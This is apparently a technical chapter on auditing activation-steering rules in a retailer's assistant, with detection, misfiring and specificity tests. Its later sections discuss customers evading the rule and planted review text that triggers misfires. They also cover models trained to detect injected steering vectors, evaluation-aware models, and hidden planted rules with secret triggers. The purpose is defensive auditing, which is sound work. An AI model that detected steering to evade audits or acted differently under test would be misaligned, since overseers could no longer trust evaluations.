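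That may be enough for the retailer, because the detector supplies the condition. The engineers should then shorten the label, and the retailer should expect most false firings to leave a customer without an answer.

Yuan and Vlachos recommend the test for models that outsiders can reach only through prompts and replies, since it doesn't require access to the weights. But the vector has to be on during the test, so an auditor with black-box access would need the operator to force it on, or would have to find enough messages that trigger the rule by mistake.

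The clean result comes from only one small Llama model. The paper also reports a test on a Qwen model with nine billion parameters, but that model answered 45.2% of the entailment problems correctly, far short of the 95% that the test requires. Its vector pushed towards "entailment" and raised that figure to 74.2%. A Gemma model would have qualified, but the paper reports no transfer result for it. The finding is more robust within the Llama model, where a vector made from the first principal component caused a similar collapse, to 44.2%, as did one made from problems in more natural language, to 35.4%.

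The paper is also inconsistent about strength. According to its main discussion, no strength restores the contradictions without ruining the entailments. But in the published results, accuracy on the main test is perfect at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and collapses only at 1.5, the strength used in the transfer test. If those results are right, a lower strength might have passed the transfer test. The auditor should run the test at the installed strength and at several others before deciding that a vector is unusable.

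### Matching the dose before comparing vectors

Auditors can also check a label by comparing the vector with others that should not carry the concept. Researchers often use random vectors of the same length, but a vector can have a larger effect than these without carrying the concept on its label. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, a function vector in a Llama model had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four comparison vectors ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the function vector scored 0.54 and a random vector 0.18, but three more structured comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A test against the random vector alone would have made the Qwen vector look specific to its task.

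Equal length does not guarantee an equal disturbance either. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the probability of a possible next token before steering and q its probability afterwards, then

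KL = the sum, over all possible tokens, of p × ln(p/q)

The KL divergence is zero if the prediction doesn't change, and about 0.10 if an even choice between two words becomes 71% to 29%. Luo and colleagues set every vector's strength so that its KL on the neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11.

For small changes, KL is roughly ½ × α² × s, where α is the strength of a vector of length one and s is the sensitivity of the model's predictions to changes in that direction. A direction with four times the sensitivity needs half the strength to reach the same KL. Luo and colleagues choose each strength without looking at the behaviour under test, so that nobody can tune the strengths to make the favoured vector perform best.

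### The three families and the pass rule

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They compared it with 320 vectors from each of three families:

- Random vectors point in any direction at all.
- Subspace vectors are random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised vectors use the same example pairs as the real vector. Each pair gives a difference, the activation for the wanted answer minus the one for the unwanted answer. Luo and colleagues reversed each difference or left it alone at random, and then averaged as usual.

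They measured how far each vector shifted the model's raw scores towards the wanted answer on 128 questions. To pass, the real vector had to beat every family on both the average shift and the seventh-worst of the 128 shifts. The second requirement was needed because a vector can do badly on some questions and still have a good average.

If k of the 320 vectors in a family do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/321. It must be below 0.01 after correcting for three comparisons. The table shows the results for the average, on which the real vector scored 4.23.

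| Family | 95% of its vectors scored below | Vectors that matched or beat 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | pass |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | pass |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | fail |

The vector failed the second requirement against all three families, so the overall verdict was negative. Its seventh-worst shift was −1.5, which means it pushed at least seven questions well in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues treat the verdict as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that the vector lacks it, because they don't know how often a good vector would fail the second requirement.

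The vector clearly did more than disturb the model, since reversing it moved the average shift to −3.90. But the random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's, so even a sizeable shift in the wanted direction is by itself weak evidence that a label is correct.

### Why sign-randomised vectors are hard to beat

Randomly reversing some of the differences often leaves the concept in the vector. Suppose each activation had two numbers, and four pairs gave the differences (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Their average is (1, 0). Reversing the last one changes the average to (0.5, 0.25). This vector is shorter, but its cosine with the original is still 0.89, and matching by KL raises its strength to make up for the lost length.

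Using more pairs does not solve this. The part of the average that lies along the original vector shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but so does the rest of it, at about the same rate. The typical size of the cosine depends instead on how much of each difference lies along the original average:

A = (typical size of the part of a difference that lies along the average) / (typical length of a difference)

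Both typical values are root mean squares. In the example, A is 1/1.12, or 0.89. For the vector in Qwen3-14B, A was 0.61, close to the measured spread of the cosines, 0.58. A quarter of the sign-randomised vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector, but none of the random vectors did. The four sign-randomised vectors that beat the real one had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

Some of the vectors that outperformed the real vector were therefore near-copies of it. Braun and colleagues linked agreement between pairs to easier steering, but this agreement also raises A and makes the sign-randomised family harder to outperform. An auditor who sees a vector fail this comparison should ask for A and the list of cosines before drawing a conclusion. She can compute both from stored activations without running the model.

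The same effect probably explains an odd result in Yuan and Vlachos's paper. A vector built after randomly relabelling the successes and failures also corrected every contradiction problem, while random vectors of the same length changed nothing.

Across all the vectors that Luo and colleagues tried, those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. Because many quite different directions produce most of the effect, successful steering does not show that the engineers' vector is the model's own representation of the concept. Luo and colleagues measured this for one behaviour at one layer of one model, and decided to do so only after seeing the main results.

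*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of vectors made by subtracting averages. Over 109 settings, they had an average gain of 0.124, while random vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled labels and vectors matched by KL all stayed near zero. The shuffled result seems to conflict with *STEERCHECK*, but a shuffled vector is as likely to point away from the concept as towards it, so large individual effects can largely cancel in the average. With only 20 vectors per family, the comparison also gives little information about the strongest of them. *How Far Can You Steer?* also cautions that vectors made by subtracting averages need not be unique representations of the behaviour.

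The sign-randomised family is useless as it stands for a CAST rule. CAST pools the examples from both sides, so swapping the two members of a pair can change only the vector's sign. The auditor can still use random vectors and subspace vectors, or build a difference of averages from the same pairs and test it alongside the installed vector.

### Vectors that passed, and the limits of the test

To check that the test could be passed, Luo and colleagues ran it on vectors with more obvious effects. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed every part of the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector meant to make text less toxic passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B.

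These runs used 512 test items, 999 comparison vectors per family, and a different sign-randomisation, which reversed exactly half the pairs in each block of 16. This version is probably easier to pass. In the two-number example, reversing any two of the four differences leaves no component along the original direction. The passes therefore show that a vector can meet the rule, but not that the same vector would have passed the version that the sycophancy vector failed.

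The p-values also assume that, if the concept made no difference, either answer in a pair was equally likely to be the wanted one. When Luo and colleagues allowed a small departure from this assumption, none of the three passes held up. They also note that matching by KL depends on the choice of neutral prompts, and that their main evidence concerns a single behaviour, with one layer tested in each model.

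The examples used to build the sycophancy vector make it doubtful that the vector represents honesty. Every wanted answer began with "No" and every unwanted one with "Yes", so the vector might just as easily represent answering "No".

### Honest correction or plain disagreement

Luo and colleagues tested for something like this with 64 facts, each used in two prompts, one where the user was wrong about the fact and one where the user was right. They scored two models in two ways, which gave four sets of results. In all four, the vector raised the score for correcting the mistaken user, which is the figure a report on this vector would naturally give. In three, it also lowered the score for agreeing with a user who was right. That pattern fits a vector for contradicting people better than one for telling the truth.

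Three people then rated the replies the models wrote. In the DeepSeek model, steering raised the share of replies with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, and did no significant harm when the user was right. In the Qwen model, the gain was under two points, too small to count. Qwen had done better than DeepSeek on the scores, so scores and written replies can lead to opposite conclusions. An automatic judge agreed too poorly with the human raters to resolve the conflict.

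The retailer's auditor can copy this design with pairs of messages that need opposite responses. For example, "Can I make them refund me?" needs a referral, while "How do I claim my refund?" needs an answer. She forces the vector on for both messages and reads the replies. If the vector improves the first reply but ruins the second, its label overstates what it does and should be shorter.

### Comparing with a vector for a rival concept

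*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes a comparison that also suits CAST rules. Engineers build a second vector the same way as the first, but for a competing concept. Anything common to both procedures, such as the effect of following any instruction at all, should affect both vectors. A random vector lacks this shared part, so comparing against it makes the first vector look more specific to its concept than it is. According to the paper's title, vectors for competing ethical frameworks are interchangeable.

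The retailer's engineers could replace "a lawyer could" in their examples with "a doctor could" and compute a second vector. The auditor would then apply each vector to the same requests for legal advice and calculate

specific effect = rise in referrals to lawyers with the lawyer vector − rise in referrals to lawyers with the doctor vector

Suppose the lawyer vector raises these referrals from 3% to 85% and the doctor vector raises them from 3% to 80%, so the specific effect is only 5 points. Both vectors would carry something like "refer the customer elsewhere", and the model would be choosing the profession from the customer's question. That might suit the retailer, but if the rule fired by mistake, the assistant could refer a customer who asked about a toaster to an electrician.

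The auditor should report both rises and the difference between them. If the doctor vector makes the model refer people with legal questions to doctors, referrals to lawyers may fall below 3%, which would make the specific effect larger even though the lawyer vector works no better.

### One direction, four behaviours

All these tests rely on the assumption that a vector has one effect, which grows with strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives two counterexamples, which target two claims in a formulation by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first claim, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept. The second, "composition as addition", is that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

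In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find one direction v and four strengths. Adding v at each strength steered the model towards a different task, and only that task. One of the four tasks was to write a reply with a negative tone. If scaling a vector changed only the intensity of its concept, the other strengths should have made the replies more or less negative, but they produced different behaviours.

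In the second, he trained two vectors that each steered well for its own task. Their sum steered for a third task unrelated to either.

Such results are possible because the later layers are nonlinear. One part of a layer might respond only when a value exceeds 1, and another might respond only above 2 and cancel the first part's effect. Steering that raises the value to 1.5 would then produce a behaviour that raising it to 3 would not. This example is hypothetical, and Hewitt does not trace the mechanism in his models.

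### Are optimised vectors a fair test?

Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent can search for any vector that has the required effects, so it may find one that never occurs when a model reads ordinary text. A difference of averages at least comes from activations that real prompts produced.

He replies that an average over thousands of dimensions is an odd object too, and that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that excludes his examples, though he accepts that someone might. He also says that trained vectors steer better than differences of averages while preserving text quality, which gives engineers a practical reason to use them.

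The objection does limit what Hewitt's experiments establish. They prove that gradient descent can find vectors like these, but they don't show how often an ordinary difference of averages changes its behaviour with strength. If the retailer's engineers subtracted averages, their vector is probably less likely to change in this way than if they trained it. The objection has little force for a trained vector, because Hewitt's vectors were also trained.

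Even if an auditor accepts the objection, she can no longer infer that a vector is safe at strength 2 because it was safe at strength 1, or that two rules are safe together because each is safe alone.

### What remains of the case for linear concepts

Hewitt accepts that language models contain a surprising amount of linear structure, and that steering by addition and linear probes both work well. His results are consistent with the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, since some directions may still behave as it describes. But he rejects relying on linearity when safety depends on it.

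This is compatible with the main defence of steering. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only some places in the model where adding a vector has predictable effects. But someone has to show that a given place is one of them, and for the retailer's rule that means measuring the effects of adding the vector there.

A simple pattern to look for is the logarithm of the concept's probability rising in a straight line as the steering strength increases. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that earlier work by Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern for linear concepts. Equal steps in strength then multiply the probability by the same factor, for example from 2% to 6% to 18%, although this cannot continue as the probability approaches 100%. For other concepts, the effects of adding a vector are less clear.

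The auditor can plot how often the model refers users to a lawyer at six or eight steering strengths. A straight line would be mild evidence that the vector behaves as its label implies over that range. A sudden bend, or a new kind of reply at intermediate strengths, would be a reason to distrust the vector's behavior at any strength she has not tested.

### Testing the exact strength and every combination

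The auditor should therefore run her main tests with the installed vector, strength and layers. If the engineers change the strength from 1.7 to 2.0, they need new results for 2.0, even if the results for 1.7 were excellent.

A graded gate or a merged rule applies the vector at varying strengths, so testing only full steering and no steering would miss the vector's effect on a near-miss message that is partly steered. The auditor should use the logs to find which strengths occur in deployment and test across that range, with extra tests at the strengths where ordinary messages cluster.

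Rules can combine once the retailer adds a second one, such as "if the customer is upset, apologise". A customer who writes "This is a disgrace, can I take you to court?" triggers both rules, and the model receives the sum of two vectors. Even if each vector passed every test alone, the two together might produce an apology that accepts blame and leaves out the referral, or something else that neither team of engineers intended.

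Even if every concept is a direction, the directions may interfere. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a geometric example. Three independent concepts can be at right angles to one another in three dimensions but not in two, so if a model has to fit them into two dimensions, pushing along one moves at least one of the others. A real model has thousands of dimensions, but it may have many more concepts than that.

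Published evidence on combined rules is limited. Kalajdzievski's four rules worked well together in one model, but they covered different kinds of prompt, so few prompts probably triggered two at once. Hewitt cites earlier studies in which steering for several concepts together was difficult, although those studies also offer ways to improve it.

Five rules can fire in 26 combinations of two or more, and ten rules in 1,013. The auditor can shorten the list by running all the detectors over the archived messages and recording which rules fire together, but a combination missing from the archive may still occur later. The engineers can prevent combinations by ranking the rules and letting only the highest-ranked one act. That is easier to test, but the upset customer with a legal question would then get either the referral or the apology, not both. If the rules can act at different strengths,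 the auditor can only sample the possible strengths for each combination.

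## Misfiring, evasion and the model's own response in use

A rule can pass all the earlier tests and still fail in use, because customers write things that weren't in the test set, and a few of them will try to evade the rule or misuse it. The model may also respond to the steering, for example by commenting on it or restarting its reply halfway through.

### When the detector reads the text

CAST checks only the prompt, and only once, so it misses legal advice that comes up only in the reply, as when a question about a radiator leads to an answer about the landlord. The log then records such a reply beside a score well on the safe side of the threshold. Moving the threshold would not help, because the prompt was about a radiator. The engineers need to check the reply as well, either with a separate classifier before the customer sees it or by running the same detector again every few dozen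 tokens. If they reuse the detector, they need to set a new threshold, because they chose the old one from prompts.

A false firing under CAST affects the whole reply. A customer who asked about a parcel may get a referral and never learn the delivery date. The referral stays in the conversation and becomes part of the model's input for the next reply, so it may affect later replies even if the rule doesn't fire again. An operator can identify a false firing from a log entry showing that the rule fired and a referral that doesn't fit the question. The operator can then remove the bad reply and generate a new one with the rule disabled.

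A false firing may also do less visible damage. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* finds that the size of a behaviour's change under steering depends largely on the behaviour itself, while the direction depends on how that behaviour interacts with the one the vector targets. If this holds for the retailer's model, the auditor can identify the assistant's easily disturbed behaviours once and check those first after any false firing.

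LIMS can respond to the assistant's own words, but its token-by-token decisions make the steering strength harder to set. The model receives the vector once for every token on which the detector fires, so a strength that suits a prompt with one such token may be wrong for a prompt with three. In the missing-information task, the detector fired on the last three tokens of the prompt. Kalajdzievski suggests the strength needs precise tuning to limit the influence of the earlier tokens. He also tried a higher threshold, chosen for the third-to-last token, where the scores were highest. The model then wrongly declined fewer questions, but the overall results did not improve.

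An auditor can recognise this problem when the log contains runs of consecutive firings and the replies are garbled or decline too much. The engineers could restrict the rule to the last token of the prompt, though it could then no longer respond to the reply. Alternatively, they could tune the strength on messages with a typical number of firings.

Even when a rule fires once per message, a fixed steering strength can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others, according to several studies cited in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026). That paper tries to predict, before the model has finished its reply, whether steering will succeed. A service with a reliable predictor could stop a bad reply early and pass the customer to a person.

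### Rules that add and remove the same behaviour

Lee and colleagues added the refusal vector to make one model refuse some subjects it had previously answered, and subtracted it to make the same model answer others it had refused. They found that doing both can weaken the new refusals, because the rules that suppress refusal may conflict with the rules that induce it.

The retailer could run into this if it added the knife rule, which stops the assistant from refusing questions about cutting meat. Suppose the legal rule adds 1.7v and the knife rule subtracts 1.7v at the same layers. A customer writes, "My new carving knife snapped and cut my hand, can I claim?" If both rules fire, the model receives

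1.7v − 1.7v = 0

and replies as if it had no rules at all. With a strength of 1.2 for the knife rule, 0.5v would remain, which may be too little to produce a referral.

The log would show that both rules fired correctly but the reply was unsteered, so better detectors wouldn't help. The retailer has to decide which rule takes priority, presumably the legal one here, and the auditor should test messages that involve both subjects. Using different vectors, such as one for "refer to a lawyer" and another for "explain safe use", might also reduce the conflict, but they could still overlap.

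### Languages, long conversations and quoted text

Other failures come from inputs that differ from the ones the engineers used to set the threshold.

| Change in the input | Sign in the log or the replies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A new language | Firing or referral rates differ sharply from those in English | Translate the test set and, if necessary, set a threshold for each language |
| A long conversation | The rule stops firing as the conversation grows, or never stops | Score the latest message separately |
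| Quoted text | Referrals follow pasted emails, contracts or reviews | Score the customer's own words separately, and add near-miss prompts with quotations |
| Text added by the service | Scores shift for everyone after a change to the system prompt or policy documents | Test through the complete service and reset the threshold |

A new language can cause problems for the detector, the vector or both. If a Polish customer's request fires the rule but the assistant answers it anyway, the vector has failed, perhaps because the engineers built it from English openings. Published evidence on this is limited. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes existing evaluations of steering as fragmented, though it mentions one benchmark, CLaS-Bench, which tests how well steering transfers between 32 languages. GAVEL's results in Spanish and Mandarin are encouraging, but they cover only detection.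 GAVEL also detects with a small neural network, whereas CAST uses a single direction.

Long conversations are a problem for any detector that averages over all the tokens it reads. If a 20-token request for legal advice comes at the end of a 2,000-token conversation, it contributes only 1% of the average. A long legal discussion can also keep the score past the threshold after the customer has moved on to asking about her parcel. This may be why the CAST detector that GAVEL rebuilt did so badly on whole conversations.

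A detector can misfire when a customer quotes text that mentions the law but isn't asking about it. For example, a customer might paste a solicitor's letter and ask only which address to use for the return. The service itself may cause the same mistake, because many assistants retrieve company documents and place them in the prompt before answering, and a returns policy may well mention statutory rights. A detector that reads the whole prompt could then fire on every question about returns, even though it passed a test that used only the customers' messages.

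### People who avoid the rule or set it off

The failures so far have been accidents, but some customers will avoid the trigger on purpose to get the legal advice that the assistant is supposed to withhold. The typical sign is one account sending several versions of the same request within a few minutes until the assistant answers. People also rephrase a question when the first answer was useless, so this pattern doesn't prove bad intent. The auditor should therefore check whether the first firing was correct. If it was, the operator can pass repeated attempts to a member of staff.

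Determined adversaries can defeat detectors that read activations, so a steering rule should not be the only protection where a missed firing could cause serious harm. For the retailer, a customer who works around the rule to get a paragraph on consumer law is probably a small risk, but a rule against dangerous instructions would need much stronger safeguards alongside it.

Someone may also trigger the rule on purpose to give other people worse service, wherever the assistant reads text that outsiders supply, such as product reviews. A competitor's review could contain enough legal language to make the assistant refer people to a lawyer whenever they ask about that product. The firings would then cluster around one product and stop when the operator removed the review. Having the detector score only the customer's own message would help. Raising the threshold for everyone would be a poor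 response, because it would also make the rule easier to avoid.

### Independent checks, score logs and reported failures

An independent check should read something other than the activations that the rule's detector reads. For the retailer, a text classifier could look for legal advice in the finished reply. Suppose the rule misses 100 legal requests in a million messages, the assistant gives advice on all of them, and the classifier catches 80% of such replies in tests. About 20 would get through if the classifier's errors were unrelated to the detector's. If both fail on the same oddly worded requests, nearly all 100 might get through. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the classifier would also flag about 1,000 ordinary replies for somebody to read.

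The operator should log each score with the message, reply, language, conversation length and rule version. A chart of the daily firing rate will show a sudden change, but the share of messages that score close to the threshold may change earlier.

Customer complaints are a biased sample of the errors. A customer whom the assistant wrongly sends to a lawyer has a reason to complain, but one who gets legal advice that the retailer's policy forbids is probably pleased. If the engineers adjusted the threshold after each complaint, they would gradually reduce false firings and increase missed firings without noticing. Regularly reviewing a random sample of replies, with extra ones from conversations about faults and refunds, corrects some of this bias.

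When somebody reports a failure, the auditor should add it to the permanent test set along with several variations. The engineers may use some of these to rebuild the detector, but she should hold back the rest, because a rule that handles the exact messages used to repair it may fail on similar ones. More training examples do not always help. Lee and colleagues found that CAST's performance levelled off quickly as they added data, and they suggest that it depends more on how well the examples represent the concept. A few dozen requests of a kind the detector has missed would probably help more than another thousand like those already in the training set. After the repair, the auditor also has to repeat the earlier tests, because a new direction or threshold can change the result for any message.

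### Models trained to notice steering

Audits that force a vector on usually assume, without saying so, that the model cannot detect it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested whether models can learn to detect added vectors. They fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. The training used vectors for 500 concepts, along with random vectors, unmodified inputs and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. The test used 121 new concepts.

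The best model reported the steering in 95.5% of trials and named the concept in 71.2%. The weakest reached 43.3%. None of the models gave a false alarm in the evaluation's 125 trials on unmodified inputs, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%. In a separate test that varied which token received the vector, one model had a false-alarm rate of 4% to 6%.

Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa gave five models 150 factual questions and steered each model towards a plausible wrong answer. The table compares each model's detection rate with how often it gave that wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

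| Model | Reports steering, before training | After training | Gives the wrong answer, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Every model became easier to steer after the training, but this may have little to do with noticing the steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the larger Qwen model's replies were incoherent before training, and an incoherent reply does not count as the wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and so gave the wrong answer more often. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a set of maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, and it raised the share of harmful requests that the larger Qwen model complied with, without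 any steering, from 1% to 23%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the computation behind the model's report does nothing to cancel the vector's effect on the reply, and that a model would have to be trained specifically to resist steering.

They also give a formula for how easy a vector should be to detect:

signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Σ describes how much activations normally vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. With only one direction, the ratio is the size of the push divided by the normal spread. If activations usually vary by about 2 units along v and the rule adds 4, the ratio is 2. The same push is easier to detect in a direction where activations normally vary less. The formula predicts that detection rises sharply with strength, and Gemma's detection rate rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

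Whether a model detects a steering vector depends as much on how engineers made the vector as on its strength. The models were trained on vectors computed as differences of averages, which is how LIMS makes its behaviour vector. Gemma detected 89% of new vectors of this kind, but only 1% of vectors of the same length made from a first principal component, which CAST uses. A trained model might therefore detect a LIMS rule but not a CAST rule, although different training could presumably change that.

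### What untrained models report

Models without such training sometimes report steering too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. When the concept was injected at a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did this before the concept had affected their text, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

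Another of his experiments suggests that a model's explanation of a steered reply may be unreliable. When he inserted the unrelated word "bread" into a model's reply, the model later called it an accident. When he also added a "bread" vector to the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. If the auditor asks the retailer's assistant why it referred a customer to a lawyer, it might similarly describe the referral as its own choice, and she would learn nothing about the rule.

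Researchers disagree about what these reports show. The simplest objection is that a vector may just make the model more likely to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect in small open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found no shift on unrelated factual questions, but steering made its models say "yes" far more often to absurd questions that resembled the one about injected thoughts.

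*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence that the objection doesn't cover every case. With the standard question, its larger models detected injections at modest rates and gave no false alarms. The paper also tested pairs of concepts that the model detected well, steering along the line between them in both directions. If a single "yes" direction explained the reports, at most one of the two opposite directions should have caused a report, but in 23.3% of the pairs both did. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, as *Introspection Fine-Tuning* acknowledges.

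Another objection, raised by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, is that models may be detecting that something is unusual, whatever the cause. Their study added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. A strange message from a customer could therefore produce the same report as a steering rule.

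A denial is no more reliable. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied any injection, although its activations contained a clear signal of the injection, which faded in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. Refusal training may contribute to such denials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A steering rule that adds refusal might therefore make the model less likely to report being steered, but the experiment tested only removal.

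### Models that recover in the middle of a reply

Some models correct a steered reply while they are still writing it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards unrelated subjects. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began to write about standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and went on to explain probability, although the steering vector remained on throughout.

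Models rarely restarted a steered reply and improved on it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in less than 1%. The models never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering caused the restarts. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so recoveries without one may be more common.

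The model need not have detected the vector to correct itself, since reading the off-topic text was evidently enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic reply, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model in the same comparison did so in 2% to 3%. With steering on, the model's continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when it started from nothing, 30.4 when it started from ordinary text on the subject, and 54.5 when it continued after its own corrections. Recent text on the subject therefore accounts for about half of the improvement after a correction, and McKenzie and colleagues leave the cause of the rest open.

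The worrying case for the retailer is a reply that begins "I can't advise on that", then says "wait, that doesn't answer your question" and gives the legal advice. This is another reason to read every reply to the end. Such a recovery may be less likely here than in the experiments, which used subjects unrelated to the prompt, because a referral to a lawyer is a sensible response to a legal question. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering for safety. Recovery might be more likely when the rule fires by mistake, because the referral then makes no sense, and in that case it would help the customer.

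When McKenzie and colleagues used a system prompt that told the model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Many customer-service prompts contain a similar instruction, so the auditor should test the rule with the retailer's actual prompt and repeat the test if that prompt changes.

### Audits that assume steering is invisible

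The auditor's own tests force the behaviour vector on, so she should check whether the steering itself affects the replies in ways the customer's message doesn't explain. She can compare how often steered and unsteered replies restart or mention interference. She can also compare replies produced with the vector forced on with replies to messages that trigger the rule in normal service. These checks can reveal a visible response to the steering, but they will not catch a model that detects the vector and changes its behaviour without comment.

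That possibility matters more when an audit uses steering to find out how a model behaves outside a test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite work by Hua and colleagues, who steered models that recognise evaluations to make them act as they do in deployment. If a model can detect the steering vector, its behaviour under steering may be another response to being tested. Because a short fine-tuning run was enough to teach detection, Fonseca Rivera and Africa think that evaluations based on steering may have a "limited window of reliability".

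Changing the prompt is an alternative to steering and sometimes works better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, and steering vectors worked less well. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Because a model can read such statements, an auditor should use both methods and investigate any difference between their results.

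The published results don't show that ordinary models detect steering and use that to deceive auditors. Models that weren't trained to report a steering vector usually fail to do so, and those that were trained to report one were easier to steer. An auditor testing a shop's legal-advice rule can probably assume that the model doesn't notice the steering, provided she checks the replies for signs that it is responding to it. That assumption is less safe for a more capable model or one whose training included examples of steering, so she should ask the provider whether the training included them.

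She should also ask about training that seems unrelated to steering. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a model called OLMo could tell injections from ordinary inputs after preference tuning, but not after its initial training or supervised fine-tuning. No single subject in the preference data was necessary for this ability. A routine update meant to make an assistant more helpful could therefore change how it responds to a steering rule, even if the rule's vectors and settings stay the same.

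## Looking for rules that nobody disclosed

The retailer's assistant may also contain a rule that nobody disclosed to the auditor, such as one that recommends the retailer's own insurance whenever a customer mentions a breakage. She knew which messages should trigger the legal-advice rule and what the assistant should then do, but she knows neither for an undisclosed rule. Even if one of her prompts triggers it, the reply may look like ordinary salesmanship.

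An auditor cannot rule out undisclosed rules by testing prompts alone. If she reads the replies to 30,000 random messages from an archive and finds nothing odd, the rule of three lets her be 95% confident that fewer than 0.01% of such messages produce a reply she would recognise as odd. That still allows up to 100 in a million. She also learns nothing about triggers that the archive doesn't contain, such as a future date, the name of an unreleased product, or a phrase known only to the person who planted the rule.

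An auditor cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences. Even if she packed 1,000 of these into each prompt, she would need a billion prompts, and longer triggers would require far more.

### Recovering a merged rule by subtraction

The easiest undisclosed rule to find is a merged rule, provided that it is the only change to the model and the auditor has the original weights. With p as the detector's direction, q as the behaviour vector and α as the strength, subtracting the original table of weights W leaves only the rule:

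D = (W + αqpᵀ) − W = αqpᵀ

Every row of D is a multiple of p and every column is a multiple of q, so D is a rank-one matrix. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, with p = (0.6, 0.8), q = (1, −2) and α = 2. Then D has the rows (1.2, 1.6) and (−2.4, −3.2), and the second row is −2 times the first. Dividing the first row by its length, 2, gives p. The first column, (1.2, −2.4), is 1.2 times q.

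For a table with millions of entries, the auditor can use the singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that writes any table as a sum of rank-one pieces:

D = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v has length one, and each s, called a singular value, gives the size of its piece. For a single merged rule, only s₁ is nonzero, apart from rounding errors. It equals |α| × |q| × |p|, or about 4.47 in the example. The vector u₁ points along q, and v₁ points along p.

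The calculation cannot recover the signs of q and p, because (−q)(−p)ᵀ equals qpᵀ. It also cannot separate the strength from the length of q. Neither limitation changes the rule's effect, because the layer uses only the product, which the auditor can reproduce exactly.

The subtraction reveals a change too small to notice in any single weight. If αq and p each had length one and 4,096 entries, each weight would typically change by about 0.00024. But all 16.8 million changes follow the same pattern, which the decomposition detects immediately.

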